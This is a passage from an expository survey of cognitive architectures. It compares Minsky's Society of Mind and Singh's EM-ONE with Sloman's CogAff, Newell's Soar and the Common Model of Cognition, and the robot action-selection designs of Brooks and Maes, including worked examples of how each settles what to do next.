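*Levels of Mental Activities* (Minsky, 2005), the draft of an earlier chapter, arranges the mind's processes in six levels. In its main example, Joan is crossing a street to deliver a report when a car approaches. She sprints across and only later remembers that she has an injured knee.

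| Level | What it deals with | What happens in Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Instinctive reactions | Events that call for an inborn response | She turns her head at a sound |
| Learned reactions | Events whose importance she had to learn | She responds to the sight of an oncoming car |
| Deliberative thinking | The possible results of different actions | She compares crossing with going back |
| Reflective thinking | Her own recent thoughts and decisions | She reconsiders her choice to run |
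| Self-reflective thinking | Herself, as someone with plans and abilities | She judges that she was reckless, given her knee |
| Self-conscious reflection | Her ideals and other people's opinions | She wonders what her friends would have thought |

The higher levels become active mostly when the lower ones have problems. Joan normally walks without thinking about it, but once her knee stops working properly, she may start planning her route.

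To reconsider her decision, Joan needs some record of how she made it. She had judged that arriving late was worse than a small risk of being hit, but had not allowed for her knee, which made her less agile. Minsky argued that a brain able to deliberate about cars could use some of the same processes to deliberate about this record.

Minsky had an imaginary psychologist object that reflection is just deliberation about deliberation, and that it is unclear why reflection should count as a separate level. He agreed that the boundaries between levels were indistinct, but kept the levels because he expected the theory to need room to grow. That is a weak reason for having these particular six levels. His more basic claim is that a mind needs some processes that work on its own recent thinking, and this could be true even if those processes use no special machinery.

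### Many representations of one situation

Changing to a new way of thinking takes time if the newly active agents must first find out what is going on. Singh, Minsky and Ian Eslick tried to avoid this delay in a design they were developing at MIT's Media Lab. It called for perhaps millions of agents, each about the size of a rule or a small subroutine. When one agent changed its description of a situation, the system would also update related descriptions, including those belonging to inactive agents. They called the links between these descriptions "panalogies", short for "parallel analogies", which do much the same job as paranomes.

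Suppose a robot is planning a route that passes Robbie, a talkative robot. The route planner deals only with space, but a panalogy tells an agency for social matters that the route goes near Robbie, and that agency concludes that there will be a delay. Updating immediately lets a critic respond while the robot is still planning. Waiting until the planner has finished means less updating, but the system may waste time on a route it will have to abandon. Singh and colleagues let the current way of thinking determine when to update.

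They also sorted agents by subject, such as physical, social or bodily matters, and combined the subjects with the six levels to make a grid. In the social column, you might react to a smile by smiling back. By deliberating, you might conclude that anyone who smiles must know you. By reflecting, you might work out why that was wrong, and by self-reflecting, you might conclude that you are bad at remembering faces. The lower levels would learn fastest, on the reasoning that a bad reflex is rarely fatal but rapid changes at the top could alter a robot's goals in damaging ways.

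The design was ambitious but largely unbuilt, and many of the critics existed only as English sentences. Singh and colleagues planned a simulated world in which researchers could turn agents on and off and measure the effect on everyday tasks, but they had no results to report.

### EM-ONE

Singh later built part of this design for his doctorate, which Minsky supervised. *EM-ONE* (Singh, 2005) describes an architecture for two simulated one-armed robots, Green and Pink, in a world of sticks and boards. Singh saw it as a return to the approach of the MIT laboratory in the early 1970s, and thought programmers could have built it with the technology of that time.

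EM-ONE stores what it knows about the world as short stories, which Singh calls commonsense narratives. In one, Green wants a stick that Pink is holding, and grasps it. Pink comes to believe that Green wants the stick, and lets go. Each story also records which events caused which, so the program can extract rules of thumb, such as that grasping an object may lead others to infer that you want it. Singh preferred stories to general rules because everyday rules nearly always have exceptions, and a story includes the circumstances in which something happened. However, what happens in a single story may itself be an exception.

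The critics contain little knowledge of sticks or boards. Most of them look for a story that resembles the present situation and borrow something from it. They fall into four groups:

- Reactive critics propose actions.
- Deliberative critics imagine what might follow from an action, or why another robot took one. The program counts the faults they find in each imagined story, discards the worst stories and develops the others.
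- Reflective critics search a record of what the other critics did to find the source of a mistake.
- Metacritics recognise the overall predicament and choose which other critics to run, so they combine the jobs of Minsky's critics and selectors.

Singh demonstrated the architecture with one scene, in which Green wants a table and finds a board with two legs attached. No story describes how to get "a table", so a metacritic restates the goal using a story that equates a table with a board and four attached sticks. A reactive critic can now propose attaching a third stick. Deliberative critics imagine that this will work, that Green will no longer be holding the stick, or that Pink will remove it. Letting go of the stick doesn't affect Green's goals, and Pink is too far away to interfere. The prediction that attaching the stick will work therefore draws the fewest criticisms, and Green goes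 ahead.

The attempt fails because there is not enough room under the board. A metacritic detects that the result differs from the prediction and activates the reflective critics. One of them finds that EM-ONE already had a story showing that a stick must fit beneath the board, but no critic had used it to make the prediction. The reflective critic adds the story to the procedure for assessing plans. When Green considers the same action again, the new procedure rejects it.

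Green now has no action left to try, so another metacritic looks for a method involving two robots. It finds a story in which Pink lifts the board while Green attaches the leg. Pink doesn't know the plan, so Green calls for help. Pink turns round and sees Green holding a stick, which could mean that Green is building the table or taking it apart. The two explanations have equal scores, and the program happens to choose the wrong one, so Pink starts to remove a leg. Green complains, then repeats the attempt while Pink watches. Pink now infers the right goal and lifts the board, and Green attaches the leg.

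The failed attempt is the best argument here for a reflective layer. Green had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it at the right time. A more careful planner could have checked every story before acting, which would have been easy in such a small library. Singh answered that no known method can efficiently draw all the useful and correct conclusions from a large body of everyday knowledge, so any practical system will overlook something and needs a way to discover what it missed. This is a good argument, but it implies that reflection should help most in systems with a lot of knowledge, and Singh demonstrated it in a system with very little.

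Singh was open about how much he had done by hand. He built only the lower three of EM-ONE's six layers: reactive, deliberative and reflective. The upper three, meant to judge the system against its models of itself and its ideals, remained proposals. One proposed critic would have flagged a robot for treating another in a way it would not want to be treated. Each of the ten steps in the table scene ran as a separate network of critics, and Singh himself supplied the starting conditions for each step and passed the resulting actions to the simulator. He had also written the critics and stories for this scene, although many critics worked in more than one step. The demonstration showed that layers of critics could produce a plausible sequence of thoughts when a programmer had provided the right knowledge, but it gave little indication of how the robots would cope with a problem Singh had not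 prepared for.

In a footnote, Singh suggested evaluating the architecture in future work by turning off the upper layers and seeing how much worse the robots did. He planned a successor called EM-TWO, but he died in 2006.

Bo Morgan, who had built much of the simulated world for EM-ONE, continued to work on the plan. Morgan (2013) lists a 2009 paper on Funk2, a programming language for tracing the activity of a large critic-selector architecture spread over many processes. Tracing matters because a reflective critic can find the cause of a mistake only if the system has recorded it. EM-ONE already recorded which critic called which and what each one added, but this becomes harder when many processes run at once. Better tracing makes reflection possible on a larger scale, but it leaves open Singh's question of how much reflection improves a robot's performance.

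### Sloman's CogAff

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, developed CogAff (short for "cognition and affect"), a scheme for comparing possible minds that uses a similar set of layers. It has a reactive layer for immediate responses, a deliberative layer for considering what might happen, and a layer for monitoring and redirecting the system's own processes. Sloman calls the last of these activities "meta-management", a term Singh credits to Sloman's student Luc Beaudoin.

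The scheme also divides a mind into perception, central processing and action. Combining these with the three layers gives nine boxes, some of which may be empty in a given animal or machine. An insect, for example, might have only reactive mechanisms. Sloman's proposal for a humanlike mind, H-CogAff, uses all three layers and adds fast alarm mechanisms that can interrupt and redirect the rest.

Sloman and Minsky agreed that a mind has to monitor itself, and that its layers need not have sharp boundaries or match separate parts of the brain. They also gave similar practical reasons for layers. It may be easier to build several modules for different kinds of situations, and another to switch between them, than one module that handles them all.

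Minsky and Sloman differed more in what they wanted to explain. Minsky concentrated on human common sense and divided the upper levels finely. Sloman wanted to know how human minds fit among all possible designs, including those of other animals, and how such designs evolve and develop. He thought Minsky paid too little attention to abilities people share with some animals, such as seeing and handling complicated objects. But he acknowledged that Minsky had made useful distinctions between levels that he himself had missed.

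Minsky and Sloman also disagreed about emotion. Minsky treated emotional states as ways of thinking. Anger, for instance, can help someone get past a problem that seems hopelessly complicated. Sloman thought this applied the word "emotion" to too many kinds of control. He also rejected the popular claim that intelligence requires emotion, because two abilities can depend on the same mechanism without either requiring the other. For example, an alarm that interrupts a plan when a car approaches may be essential even if the fear it sometimes produces is not.

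The similarity between the two schemes is only modest evidence for layers. Sloman and Minsky had discussed their ideas for years, and Sloman was a reader of Singh's thesis, so they did not reach their conclusions independently. CogAff is also mainly a way to describe designs, and a design can fit its categories and still work badly.

### The charge of a hidden controller

Adding layers seems to bring back the intelligent controller that Minsky had tried to remove from agents such as Builder. If metacritics determine whether a robot acts, deliberates or reflects, the top layer looks like such a controller.

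In his chapter on levels, Minsky imagined an "individualist" who complains that no level controls the rest and asks where to find the Self that makes the decisions. Minsky called this "a real dilemma". Without some way to manage itself, a system this complex would jump aimlessly from one thing to another, but if all control were in one place, a single mistake there could ruin everything. He therefore proposed that minds use several methods of control.

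He also denied that any part could know enough to be a little person in charge. Closer To Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind* quotes him in 2007: "there's no place that knows everything", because too much happens in the brain for any one part to follow. In *The Self*, another draft chapter, Minsky (2005) applies the same idea to self-knowledge, arguing that people need multiple models of themselves. One of those models may represent a single self that makes all the decisions, which would explain why people believe they have such a self.

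EM-ONE supports part of this answer. Its metacritics are pattern-matching rules like the other critics, so they are not little people. Critics and metacritics can also influence each other. In the table scene, a reflective critic changed one of the metacritics that supervised deliberation. The reactive critics can run with all the higher layers turned off.

However, EM-ONE also has a root metacritic, named "meta", that calls each of the others in turn. Singh pointed out that the robots' circumstances determine which critics then respond, so the system doesn't go through a fixed sequence of thoughts. That makes its behaviour flexible, but control still starts from the root metacritic, which can be a central controller without being intelligent.

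The 2004 design came closer to Minsky's ideal. The system's current way of thinking influences how it chooses the next one, so the method of choosing can change too. Singh and colleagues described the result as a mind with no "central control". They had not yet shown that such a system would settle on a useful way of thinking instead of drifting from one to another.

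## The case for one control structure, and the charge that Minsky's theory lacks one

Allen Newell wanted a mind that could not drift from one way of thinking to another without settling, so he had it make every choice through one procedure, no matter how many pieces of knowledge bear on that choice.

### A single explorer

Newell wrote in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality", like an explorer who carries one context everywhere. With one shared context, a fact learned for one purpose is available for every later decision. An explorer who finds a river too deep to cross will remember this when she considers another route across it, while six explorers who never meet may each have to walk to the river to find out. Similarly, if the agent Find detects that a block is glued to the floor and only Find stores that fact, the agent Get will still pull at the block unless a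 programmer foresaw that Get would need it.

Another reason for a single control structure is that a mind's processes share one body. A child has only two hands, so however many processes are active inside her, something has to determine where the hands go next. Minsky's agents mostly do this by inhibiting one another, while Newell's designs bring all the relevant knowledge together in one place before the hands move. The mind can still have thousands of parts, as long as they all contribute to the same decision.

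*Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) draws a broader argument from ordinary computers. A processor repeats one short cycle of fetching an instruction, interpreting it and carrying it out. It can keep an inventory, play a game or edit a manuscript by running different programs. Human behaviour is just as varied, so a natural hypothesis is that it also comes from one fixed set of mechanisms working on different knowledge. This is a good reply to Minsky's argument from the variety of ordinary problems, because a single mechanism may be able to apply all the different kinds of knowledge those problems require.

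But if any programmable machine can do any of these jobs, it is unclear why a mind should have one architecture and not another. Newell and colleagues answered by listing ten requirements that a human mind must meet simultaneously. These include acting in real time, using vast amounts of knowledge, learning continuously, developing from infancy, living in a community and having a sense of self. The requirements conflict with one another. A pedestrian who checked everything she knew before each step would use all her knowledge but be too slow to cross the road. Newell and colleagues conceded that nobody could tell how complete the list was.

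### How Soar makes a decision

John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Newell started building Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, which is a set of possible situations and the operators that turn one into another. In tower-building, the situations are arrangements of blocks and the operators are moves, such as putting a brick on the tower. According to *SOAR* (Murdock and Davies, 1997), the main claim of a 1987 paper on the design is that this kind of goal-directed search, carried out by if-then rules, can support a broad range of reasoning.

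Soar keeps the current situation in a working memory and its rules in a long-term memory. Suppose it has to finish a tower with two loose bricks, one wide and one narrow. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Every rule whose conditions match the working memory fires, and many can fire at once. Some of them propose operators. Here, one proposal is to stack the wide brick next, and another is to stack the narrow one.
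2. Other rules evaluate the proposals by adding preferences, such as that one operator is better than another or that one is unacceptable.
3. When no more rules can fire, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select one operator.
4. Further rules apply the operator, which changes the situation in working memory or sends a command to the arm.

The decision procedure has no knowledge of bricks and only works out what a set of preferences implies. If the preferences rank the wide brick above the narrow one and no rule rejects it, the procedure selects the wide brick. Soar therefore has a central controller, but the controller is not a little person who understands towers. All of Soar's knowledge about towers is in its rules, and a single rule is about as simple as one of Minsky's agents.

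If no rule determines which brick should go first, the two proposals tie and Soar reaches an impasse. It automatically creates a subgoal to break the tie and runs the same cycle on it, with the same long-term memory. It simulates stacking the narrow brick and then the wide one, and a rule predicts that the wide brick will fall. It then simulates the opposite order, and the tower stands. The subgoal produces a preference for placing the wide brick first, which breaks the tie, and Soar resumes building. If Soar had reached another impasse during the simulation, it would have created a further subgoal.

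Ties are only one kind of impasse:

| Impasse | What causes it | An example from tower-building |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Several operators are acceptable, and no preference separates them | Either brick could go next |
| Conflict | Preferences contradict one another | One rule prefers the wide brick because it is steadier, and another prefers the narrow one because it is closer |
| No operator | No rule proposes anything to do | There are no loose bricks in sight |
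| No way to apply the operator | Soar has selected an operator, but no rule carries it out | Soar has decided to stack the wide brick but has no rule for picking up something that wide |

Soar learns from impasses by chunking. It traces the result of a subgoal back to the facts about the original situation that the reasoning depended on, and turns them into a new rule. In this case the rule might be that if two bricks both have to go on the tower, the wider one should go first. The rule leaves out the bricks' colours because the reasoning never used them. The next time Soar has a wide and a narrow brick to place, the new rule fires during evaluation and prevents the tie.

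A chunk repeats any mistake in the reasoning that produced it. If Soar ignored what the bricks were made of when it imagined the tower, it will also put a wide brick made of soft foam at the bottom. Some chunks also take so long to match against working memory that learning them slows the system down, as Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom reported in 1990.

As an account of human learning, chunking makes fairly specific predictions. TECFA's *Soar (A. Newell et al.)*, a summary from an educational-technology unit in Geneva, lists several. People learn at the rate they meet impasses, about one chunk every two seconds on average. Rehearsal helps only if it creates new chunks. A skill transfers to another task only to the extent that the tasks share elements, unless the rules are abstract.

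The strongest technical argument for Soar is that its single cycle supports several problem-solving methods. Soar can break a tie by looking several moves ahead, by choosing the move with the best immediate result, or by choosing the move that most reduces the difference from the goal. AI textbooks present these as separate methods, but in Soar each requires only some extra rules, and the main cycle stays the same. The third method does the job of Minsky's difference-engine, and both come from the General Problem Solver. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1989) went on to examine the design as a basis for general intelligence, in machines as well as people, in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*.

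Impasses occur when Soar's knowledge is missing or contradictory, but not when it is wrong. If a rule gives the narrow brick a clear preference, Soar will stack it first, the wide brick will fall off, and the same thing will happen on the next attempt. Soar can stop repeating the mistake only if it has other rules that detect the repetition, which is the job Minsky gave to the B-brain.

### Why an integrated system was not enough

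Newell was trying to change psychology as well as AI. In his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he proposed Soar as a candidate for a single theory of perception, thought and action. His *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (online 2011) explains that he wanted such a theory because researchers had found a massive number of reliable regularities in human behaviour and had many small theories of them, but the theories didn't fit together.

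An engineer could connect a vision program, a planner and a speech program by defining the messages they exchange, and each program would keep its own memory and way of learning. A unified theory has to do all three jobs with the same mechanisms, which makes it much easier to prove wrong. Suppose experiments on pressing a button when a light comes on put the length of the basic cycle at a twentieth of a second. A psychologist who then models mental arithmetic has to use the same figure, even if a tenth of a second would fit the arithmetic better. A single theory with three adjustable numbers can be adjusted far less to fit the data than ten separate theories that cover the same ground with three each, or thirty in total.

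Newell and colleagues also argued that nearly every complete human act involves most of the functions that psychologists study separately. Someone who answers a question by pressing a key has to see the question, encode it, retrieve something from memory, choose a response and move a finger. An experimenter who models only the retrieval leaves the other steps unexamined, although any of them might explain the result.

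They added that the architecture is most visible where it fails. If it let people use their knowledge perfectly, anyone could predict what a person would do from her goals, situation and knowledge alone. Slips of the tongue, forgotten names and visual illusions reveal its workings, so on this view much of psychology is already the study of one architecture.

These are good reasons to want a unified theory of human beings. An engineer has less need of one, since a robot doesn't have to forget names the way people do, and its vision program can work on different principles from its planner. Engineers want unity for Newell's earlier reason, that knowledge gained in one part of a system should be usable in all the others.

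A unified theory also doesn't need unified control. Minsky used one mechanism, the K-line, to explain memory, the representation of objects and much of the communication between agents, without any central decision procedure. Newell's arguments about data and adjustable parameters would support a theory of that kind just as well, if someone made it precise enough to test. The case for a single decision procedure rests on the shared context, the single body, and how well Soar works.

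### What the Common Model fixes

Soar became less uniform after Newell's death in 1992. The version in his book had one kind of long-term memory, made of rules, and one way to learn. Laird's group later added separate memories for facts and for past episodes, learning from rewards, and a system for mental imagery. Minsky could have cited each addition as support for diversity, but the later Soar still selects its operators through one decision procedure, and the added memories place what they retrieve in the same working memory.

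In 2017, Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere described what they thought builders of humanlike architectures had come to agree on. They called it a standard model of the mind, which researchers now call the Common Model of Cognition. They based it mainly on Soar, on Sigma, which Rosenbloom built later, and on ACT-R, which Lebiere had helped develop from John Anderson's earlier Act*.

The model has five main components: perception, motor control, working memory, a declarative memory for facts and a procedural memory for skills. They can all operate at the same time, and they exchange information mostly through working memory. The system selects one deliberate action per cycle, which lasts about 50 milliseconds in people, and procedural memory directs the system by changing what is in working memory. Long stretches of behaviour, such as planning a journey, consist of many cycles, and there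 is no separate module for planning or metacognition. The system can learn all the contents of its long-term memories, and it learns as a by-product of doing things.

This is essentially Newell's design with more components. It leaves a lot open, including the exact form of the rules and how memory retrieval works. The agreement also comes from a small group of researchers. Laird and Rosenbloom built Soar together, and both Soar and ACT-R were developed at Carnegie Mellon, so they very likely shared some assumptions.

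Brain scans provide some independent evidence. In 2021, Andrea Stocco and colleagues matched the Common Model's components to brain regions and used the model to predict how activity in each region would influence the others. They tested the predictions on scans of 200 people performing seven kinds of task. The model explained the data much better than six alternatives, three hierarchical and three hub-and-spoke. This supports the model's account of which parts communicate. It is weaker evidence that one procedure makes every decision, because a region that takes part in all seven tasks could contain either one decision procedure or many competing agents.

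### Three complaints about Minsky's theory

In 1991 *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews of *The Society of Mind*, by Michael Dyer, Matthew Ginsberg, George Reeke and Stephen Smoliar, followed by a reply from Minsky. *Contemplating Minds* (Clancey, Smoliar and Stefik, 1994), a collection about competing theories of mind, reprinted the exchange. It put Newell's book under "Symbolic Models of Mind" and Minsky's under "Architectures of Interaction", which is roughly how the two camps saw themselves.

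Discussions of Minsky's theory can easily confuse three complaints: that it has no mathematics, that it gives programmers nothing definite to implement, and that it has no unified control. A theory could have any of these faults without the others. For example, neural networks have plenty of mathematics but often no central controller. Winston's robot ran as a program, though there was very little mathematics behind its organisation.

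Minsky's theory has some mathematics. Mooers's scheme for sharing lines lets an engineer calculate how often a signal will turn on the wrong agent. But the theory's account of conflict, where mathematics is most needed, has very little. Cross-exclusion is supposed to leave only one agent active, and whether it does depends on a number Minsky didn't supply.

Suppose Builder has a support of 10 and Wrecker a support of 8, and each reduces the other's activity by *k* times its own activity, with zero as the minimum. While both are active,

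*B* = 10 − *kW* and *W* = 8 − *kB*.

If *k* is 0.5, the agents settle at *B* = 8 and *W* = 4. Both stay active, and the child builds and wrecks at once. If *k* is 2, only one can stay active, but it need not be the one with more support. Builder at 10 holds Wrecker at zero, but Wrecker at 8 would also hold Builder at zero, so whichever starts first can win. Two lines of algebra are enough to show this, and a designer needs to know it before relying on cross-exclusion.

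Minsky distrusted formal theories because he thought most work on computational complexity dealt either with worst cases, which rarely matter in practice, or with averages that give every situation equal weight, however unlikely. This is a fair objection to judging a whole mind by those theories, but it doesn't justify leaving out small calculations like the one above.

The complaint about implementation is the best supported. Singh, one of Minsky's allies, pointed out that Soar had gone through a series of implementations and the Society of Mind had not. There had been partial attempts to build Minsky's theory. Robert Hearn, a student at MIT, used polynemes, pronomes and trans-frames to control a simulated robot, then worked on a programming language based on K-lines. Singh said the main difficulty with such languages was finding a level of description that was convenient for a programmer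 and could still be translated into simple agents.

Minsky had expected this complaint. In his 1977 paper he predicted that some AI researchers would "cry out for more lower-level details". He replied that the field was short of good ideas about how a whole mind might be organised, and that details would miss the point if machines that used them couldn't be made to think. Putting organisation before details was reasonable in 1977, but this defence was less convincing by 1991, when the theory was already at book length.

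The reviews did supply some of the missing detail. Dyer offered several ways to represent frames in a neural network, where Minsky had used pronomes to keep track of which thing plays which role. One was Lokendra Shastri's SHRUTI, which relies on timing. To represent a brick on top of an arch, the units for "brick" and "upper object" fire together, and the units for "arch" and "lower object" fire together at a different moment. To represent an arch on top of a brick, "arch" fires with "upper object" and "brick" with "lower object". This timing replaces two temporary memories, so the network needs no separate places to store anything.

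Minsky's reply added detail to his proposal that large agencies communicate by rebuilding ideas step by step. A process he called a grammar-tactic produces the signal for each step, and an inverse-grammar-tactic in the receiving agency responds to it. If the sender retrieves its frame for giving and fills in the giver, the receiver gets signals to retrieve its own frame for giving and fill in the same place. Minsky also explained that he had "recycled the old words" agent and agency because English had no standard words for the outside and inside views of one process, but this doesn't help a programmer decide how large to make each agent.

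The complaint about control follows most directly from Newell's position, but other researchers reached it on different grounds. Sengers (1998) wrote about programs meant to represent a complete person, animal or character, built from independent behaviours. She considered how to combine those behaviours into one agent a major open question. She was criticising that tradition of building agents, but the question applies equally to Builder and the agents around it.

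A post on Foresight Institute's blog takes almost the opposite view, that the Society of Mind is itself a theory of control. It compares AI to early aviation, when other inventors had engines and wings but the Wright brothers also knew how to control a plane in the air. On this account, engineers already have many narrow programs that could serve as agents, and Minsky's theory suggests how to control them when they run together.

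Minsky answered that a mind doesn't need a single source of order. In 1977 he wrote that agents form "local, quasi-political hierarchies", and that a coherent personality eventually emerges from their interactions under elaborate genetic control. In this account, some agencies compare behaviour with images of the self acquired in childhood. He added in his paper on K-lines that there is little to say about mental states if the mind is unitary. If it has many partly independent agents, a mood or a half-formed plan can be a state of some of them, and a person can be annoyed and still add up a bill.

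Carl Hewitt, a student of Minsky and Papert, had a simpler way to do without central control. His Actors, from the mid-1970s, were small active programs that solved problems by sending one another messages. Hewitt found that with good conventions for messages he could drop what he called "hairy control structure". Minsky couldn't simply adopt this solution, because his agents share no language.

Minsky's theory does have control mechanisms, including managers, cross-exclusion, censors and B-brains. It has no single control procedure, but Minsky intended that, so it counts as a fault only if Newell was right. The more damaging complaint is that Minsky didn't work out how his mechanisms combine. Suppose a long conflict between Builder and Wrecker is weakening Play, while a manager above them is bringing in a third agency to settle it. If Play loses to Eat just before the third agency is ready,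 the child abandons a game that was about to go well. The theory doesn't determine whether Play should stay in control until then. In Soar, the fixed decision procedure settles the equivalent question before the program starts.

### Minsky's review of Newell

Two years after his own book was reviewed, Minsky was one of several people who reviewed *Unified Theories of Cognition* for the same journal. Newell had died by then, and Rosenbloom and Laird wrote the response. Minsky pointed out how much his theory and Newell's had in common, though they look like opposites. He compared chunking to the formation of K-lines, and Soar's response to an impasse to the way mental managers bring in new agents when the active ones conflict.

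Chunks closely resemble K-lines. Both store something at the moment of success and make it available for similar problems later. But a chunk has an explicit condition that determines when it applies, while a K-line needs other machinery to select it. Chunking also avoids a problem with the red paint, which marks the wrench that didn't fit along with the tools that worked. Soar traces a result back through the reasoning that produced it, so moves it tried and abandoned usually don't affect the new rule. However, this also loses the false starts that Singh wanted K-lines to keep.

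The comparison between impasses and managers is looser. In both cases a disagreement causes the system to look at the problem in another way instead of averaging the options. In Soar, though, every disagreement leads to a subgoal and another round of the same cycle, whether it is a tie over bricks or a conflict between eating and playing. Minsky's managers are specialists. Appearance and History can settle a question about the amount of water in a glass, but they cannot help resolve a fight between Builder and Wrecker. Soar's way is easier to build and understand, while Minsky's could be faster and better suited to each kind of conflict, provided the mind somehow acquires the right manager for each one.

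Singh thought the deepest difference between Soar and Minsky's theory was one of attitude. Soar's developers looked for the smallest set of mechanisms that would support the widest range of thinking, while Minsky looked for the differences between kinds of thinking. A programmer could build a society of agents on top of Soar, though Soar's users typically don't. This suggests that the dispute is partly about which level is worth studying, much as one person may study processors and another the programs that run on them.

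Singh defends Minsky's side by arguing that every architecture makes some things easy and others hard, so no single set of mechanisms has a special advantage. He would rather ask how to get several architectures to work together. That is a sensible question for an engineer, but it leaves Newell's question unanswered, because something still has to determine which of the architectures sharing a body moves the hand.

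### Soar's own missing details

Soar's supporters could at least point to a running program, but a program can run without the theory behind it being well specified. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), an article in *Cognition*, called Soar an impressive body of research but "ill specified" as a theory of either computation or psychology. It also judged Soar's methodological foundations insecure and concluded that Soar didn't stand up to close empirical testing as a unified theory.

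One problem the article raised was irrelevant specification. A programmer has to settle every detail to make a program run, including many that have nothing to do with the mind. For example, the code has to store its rules in some order, but nobody thinks people store theirs that way. Unless the theorist marks which details are claims about people and which are programming conveniences, an experiment that contradicts the program may not contradict the theory. Soar's readers had more details than they could interpret, a different problem from that of Minsky's readers, who had too few to build a program.

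Rules make this harder because Soar's architecture fixes the cycle, but a researcher who models mental arithmetic still has to write the rules for arithmetic. If the model takes too long to add two numbers, the fault could lie in the architecture or in the rules, and the rules are much easier to change. Newell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this, writing that an architecture's effects on behaviour are difficult to see because the programs it runs cover them up, and that two architectures are extremely difficult to compare because each divides up the world in its own way.

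The 1995 article also compared Newell's project to the grand psychological theories of the 1930s and found that he had no adequate answer to the difficulties those theories had faced. It concluded that unified theories need rigorous testing and great care about method, but not that they are impossible. By the article's standard, Soar was ahead of the Society of Mind because Soar's critics had something to test.

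## Can simple agents settle what to do next without a central controller?

Like Soar's supporters, several researchers in the 1980s and 1990s had running programs. They built robots and simulated animals out of simple parts, and their results are evidence about whether such parts need a single procedure to choose between them.

### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built the rules for choosing what to do next into the robot's wiring. His subsumption architecture of 1986 divides a robot's controller into layers of finite-state machines, devices with a few possible states and fixed rules for changing from one to another. The bottom layer avoids obstacles, the next makes the robot wander, and a higher one makes it explore. Each machine receives its own raw sensor data and runs all the time. A machine in a higher layer can block or replace the output of one in a lower layer.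 For example, the direction set by the exploring layer can replace the random heading from the wandering layer.

The designer of such a robot weighs exploring against wandering when deciding which wires override which, so no part of the robot has to. This suits choices that always come out the same way. But whether a thirsty animal near a predator should drink or run depends on how thirsty it is and how close the predator is. A programmer could add rules for this, but the architecture doesn't supply them. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, therefore considered the architecture a technique for building many different control schemes. He left it out when he tested such schemes on a simulated animal, though he agreed that it had worked well on robots.

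Brooks later made these robots easier to program with his Behavior Language. Singh describes it as a Lisp-like language and says a compiler turns its programs into finite-state machines. Programmers could therefore work in a convenient language while building the robots from simple parts. The programmer still set most of the priorities. According to *Modularity and Specialized Learning*, researchers sometimes added learning modules to such robots but never made learning a systematic part of the approach.

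### Maes's network

Pattie Maes, also at MIT, wanted a robot to work out its priorities afresh at every moment. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) describes a robot as a collection of "competence modules" that affect one another's activity and so determine what the robot does. Maes compared these modules to Minsky's mindless agents, although a typical module, such as one for picking up a board, does about as much as Minsky's Get or Put agents.

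Each module contains a program for its action and three lists. The first holds its preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can run. The second holds the facts it should make true, and the third holds the facts it should make false. Each module also has an activation level, a number that rises and falls as energy flows through the network. On every cycle, the network updates this number as follows:

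*new activation* = *r* × (*old activation* + *S* + *G* − *P* + *B* + *F* − *C*)

| Term | Where it comes from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | A precondition of the module that is true now | φ / *NM* |
| *G* | A goal the module would achieve | γ / *NM* |
| *P* | An achieved goal the module would undo | δ / *NM* |
| *B* | Another module that can't run yet and needs one of this module's effects | *a* / *NM* |
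| *F* | Another module that can run now and would supply a missing precondition of this one | (φ/γ) × *a* / *NM* |
| *C* | Another module with a true precondition that this one would undo | (δ/γ) × *a* / *NM* |

Here *a* is the other module's activation on the previous cycle. The designer sets φ, γ and δ, which control how strongly the network responds to the situation, to its goals and to conflicts. *N* is the number of modules that have the relevant fact on the same kind of list, and *M* is the length of the receiving module's list. If three modules could achieve a goal, a module with one effect gets a third of the goal's energy, and a module with two effects gets a sixth. *r* rescales all the activation levels so that their average equals a fixed number, π.

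A module acts if all its preconditions are true, its activation is above a threshold θ, and no other module that meets both conditions has higher activation. After a module acts, its activation drops to zero. If no module qualifies, the threshold falls by 10% and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a robot's goal is to get a brick onto a tower, and a brick is within reach. The Pick-up module needs a brick within reach and puts it in the hand. The Stack module needs a brick in the hand and puts it on the tower. The Kick module also needs a brick within reach, but sends it out of reach. Let φ = 20, γ = 40, δ = 20, π = 20 and θ = 24, with every module starting at zero.

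On the first cycle, Pick-up and Kick share the energy from the brick and get 10 each, while Stack gets 40 from the goal. The average is already 20, so rescaling changes nothing. Stack has the highest level but can't run with an empty hand, and the other two are below the threshold, which falls to 21.6. The second cycle goes like this:

| Module | Carried over | Situation | Goal | Other modules | Total | After rescaling |
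|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-up | 10 | 10 | 0 | +40 from Stack | 60 | 22.5 |
| Stack | 40 | 0 | 40 | +5 from Pick-up | 85 | 31.9 |
| Kick | 10 | 10 | 0 | −5 because of Pick-up | 15 | 5.6 |

Pick-up is now above the threshold, so the robot picks up the brick. Stack can then run on the next cycle, when its activation climbs to about 47 and the robot stacks the brick. The order comes from activation flowing backwards from the goal until it reaches something the robot can do now, and no module contains the plan "pick up, then stack".

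The threshold determines how far that energy can travel. If the threshold had started at 9, Pick-up and Kick would have tied on the first cycle. The network would then have picked one at random, so the robot would have kicked the brick away half the time.

Maes's network is less decentralised than it looks. Rescaling requires the sum of all activation levels, the threshold is the same for every module, and the last step compares every module that could run. Every choice passes through that last step, a single decision procedure that, like Soar's, contains no knowledge of bricks.

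Cross-exclusion could replace the final comparison, as in a small neural network that Ludlow proposed in 1980. But Tyrrell points out that when agents inhibit each other strongly, the winner stays active even after a rival has gained slightly more support. A robot with purely local selection therefore tends to stick with what it is doing, which helps it finish a tower but slows its response to small changes.

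### Trouble in longer chains

Maes (1991) reported in *Adaptive Action Selection* that her networks could look ahead and take advantage of opportunities, but that their five parameters were hard to set. Changing one altered the effect of the others, and values that suited one task didn't adjust when the task changed. The networks also got stuck. Sometimes the activation levels stopped changing before any module reached the threshold, which didn't fall automatically in this version. At other times the same modules kept acting without making progress. No single module could detect either problem, because each responded only to its own links.

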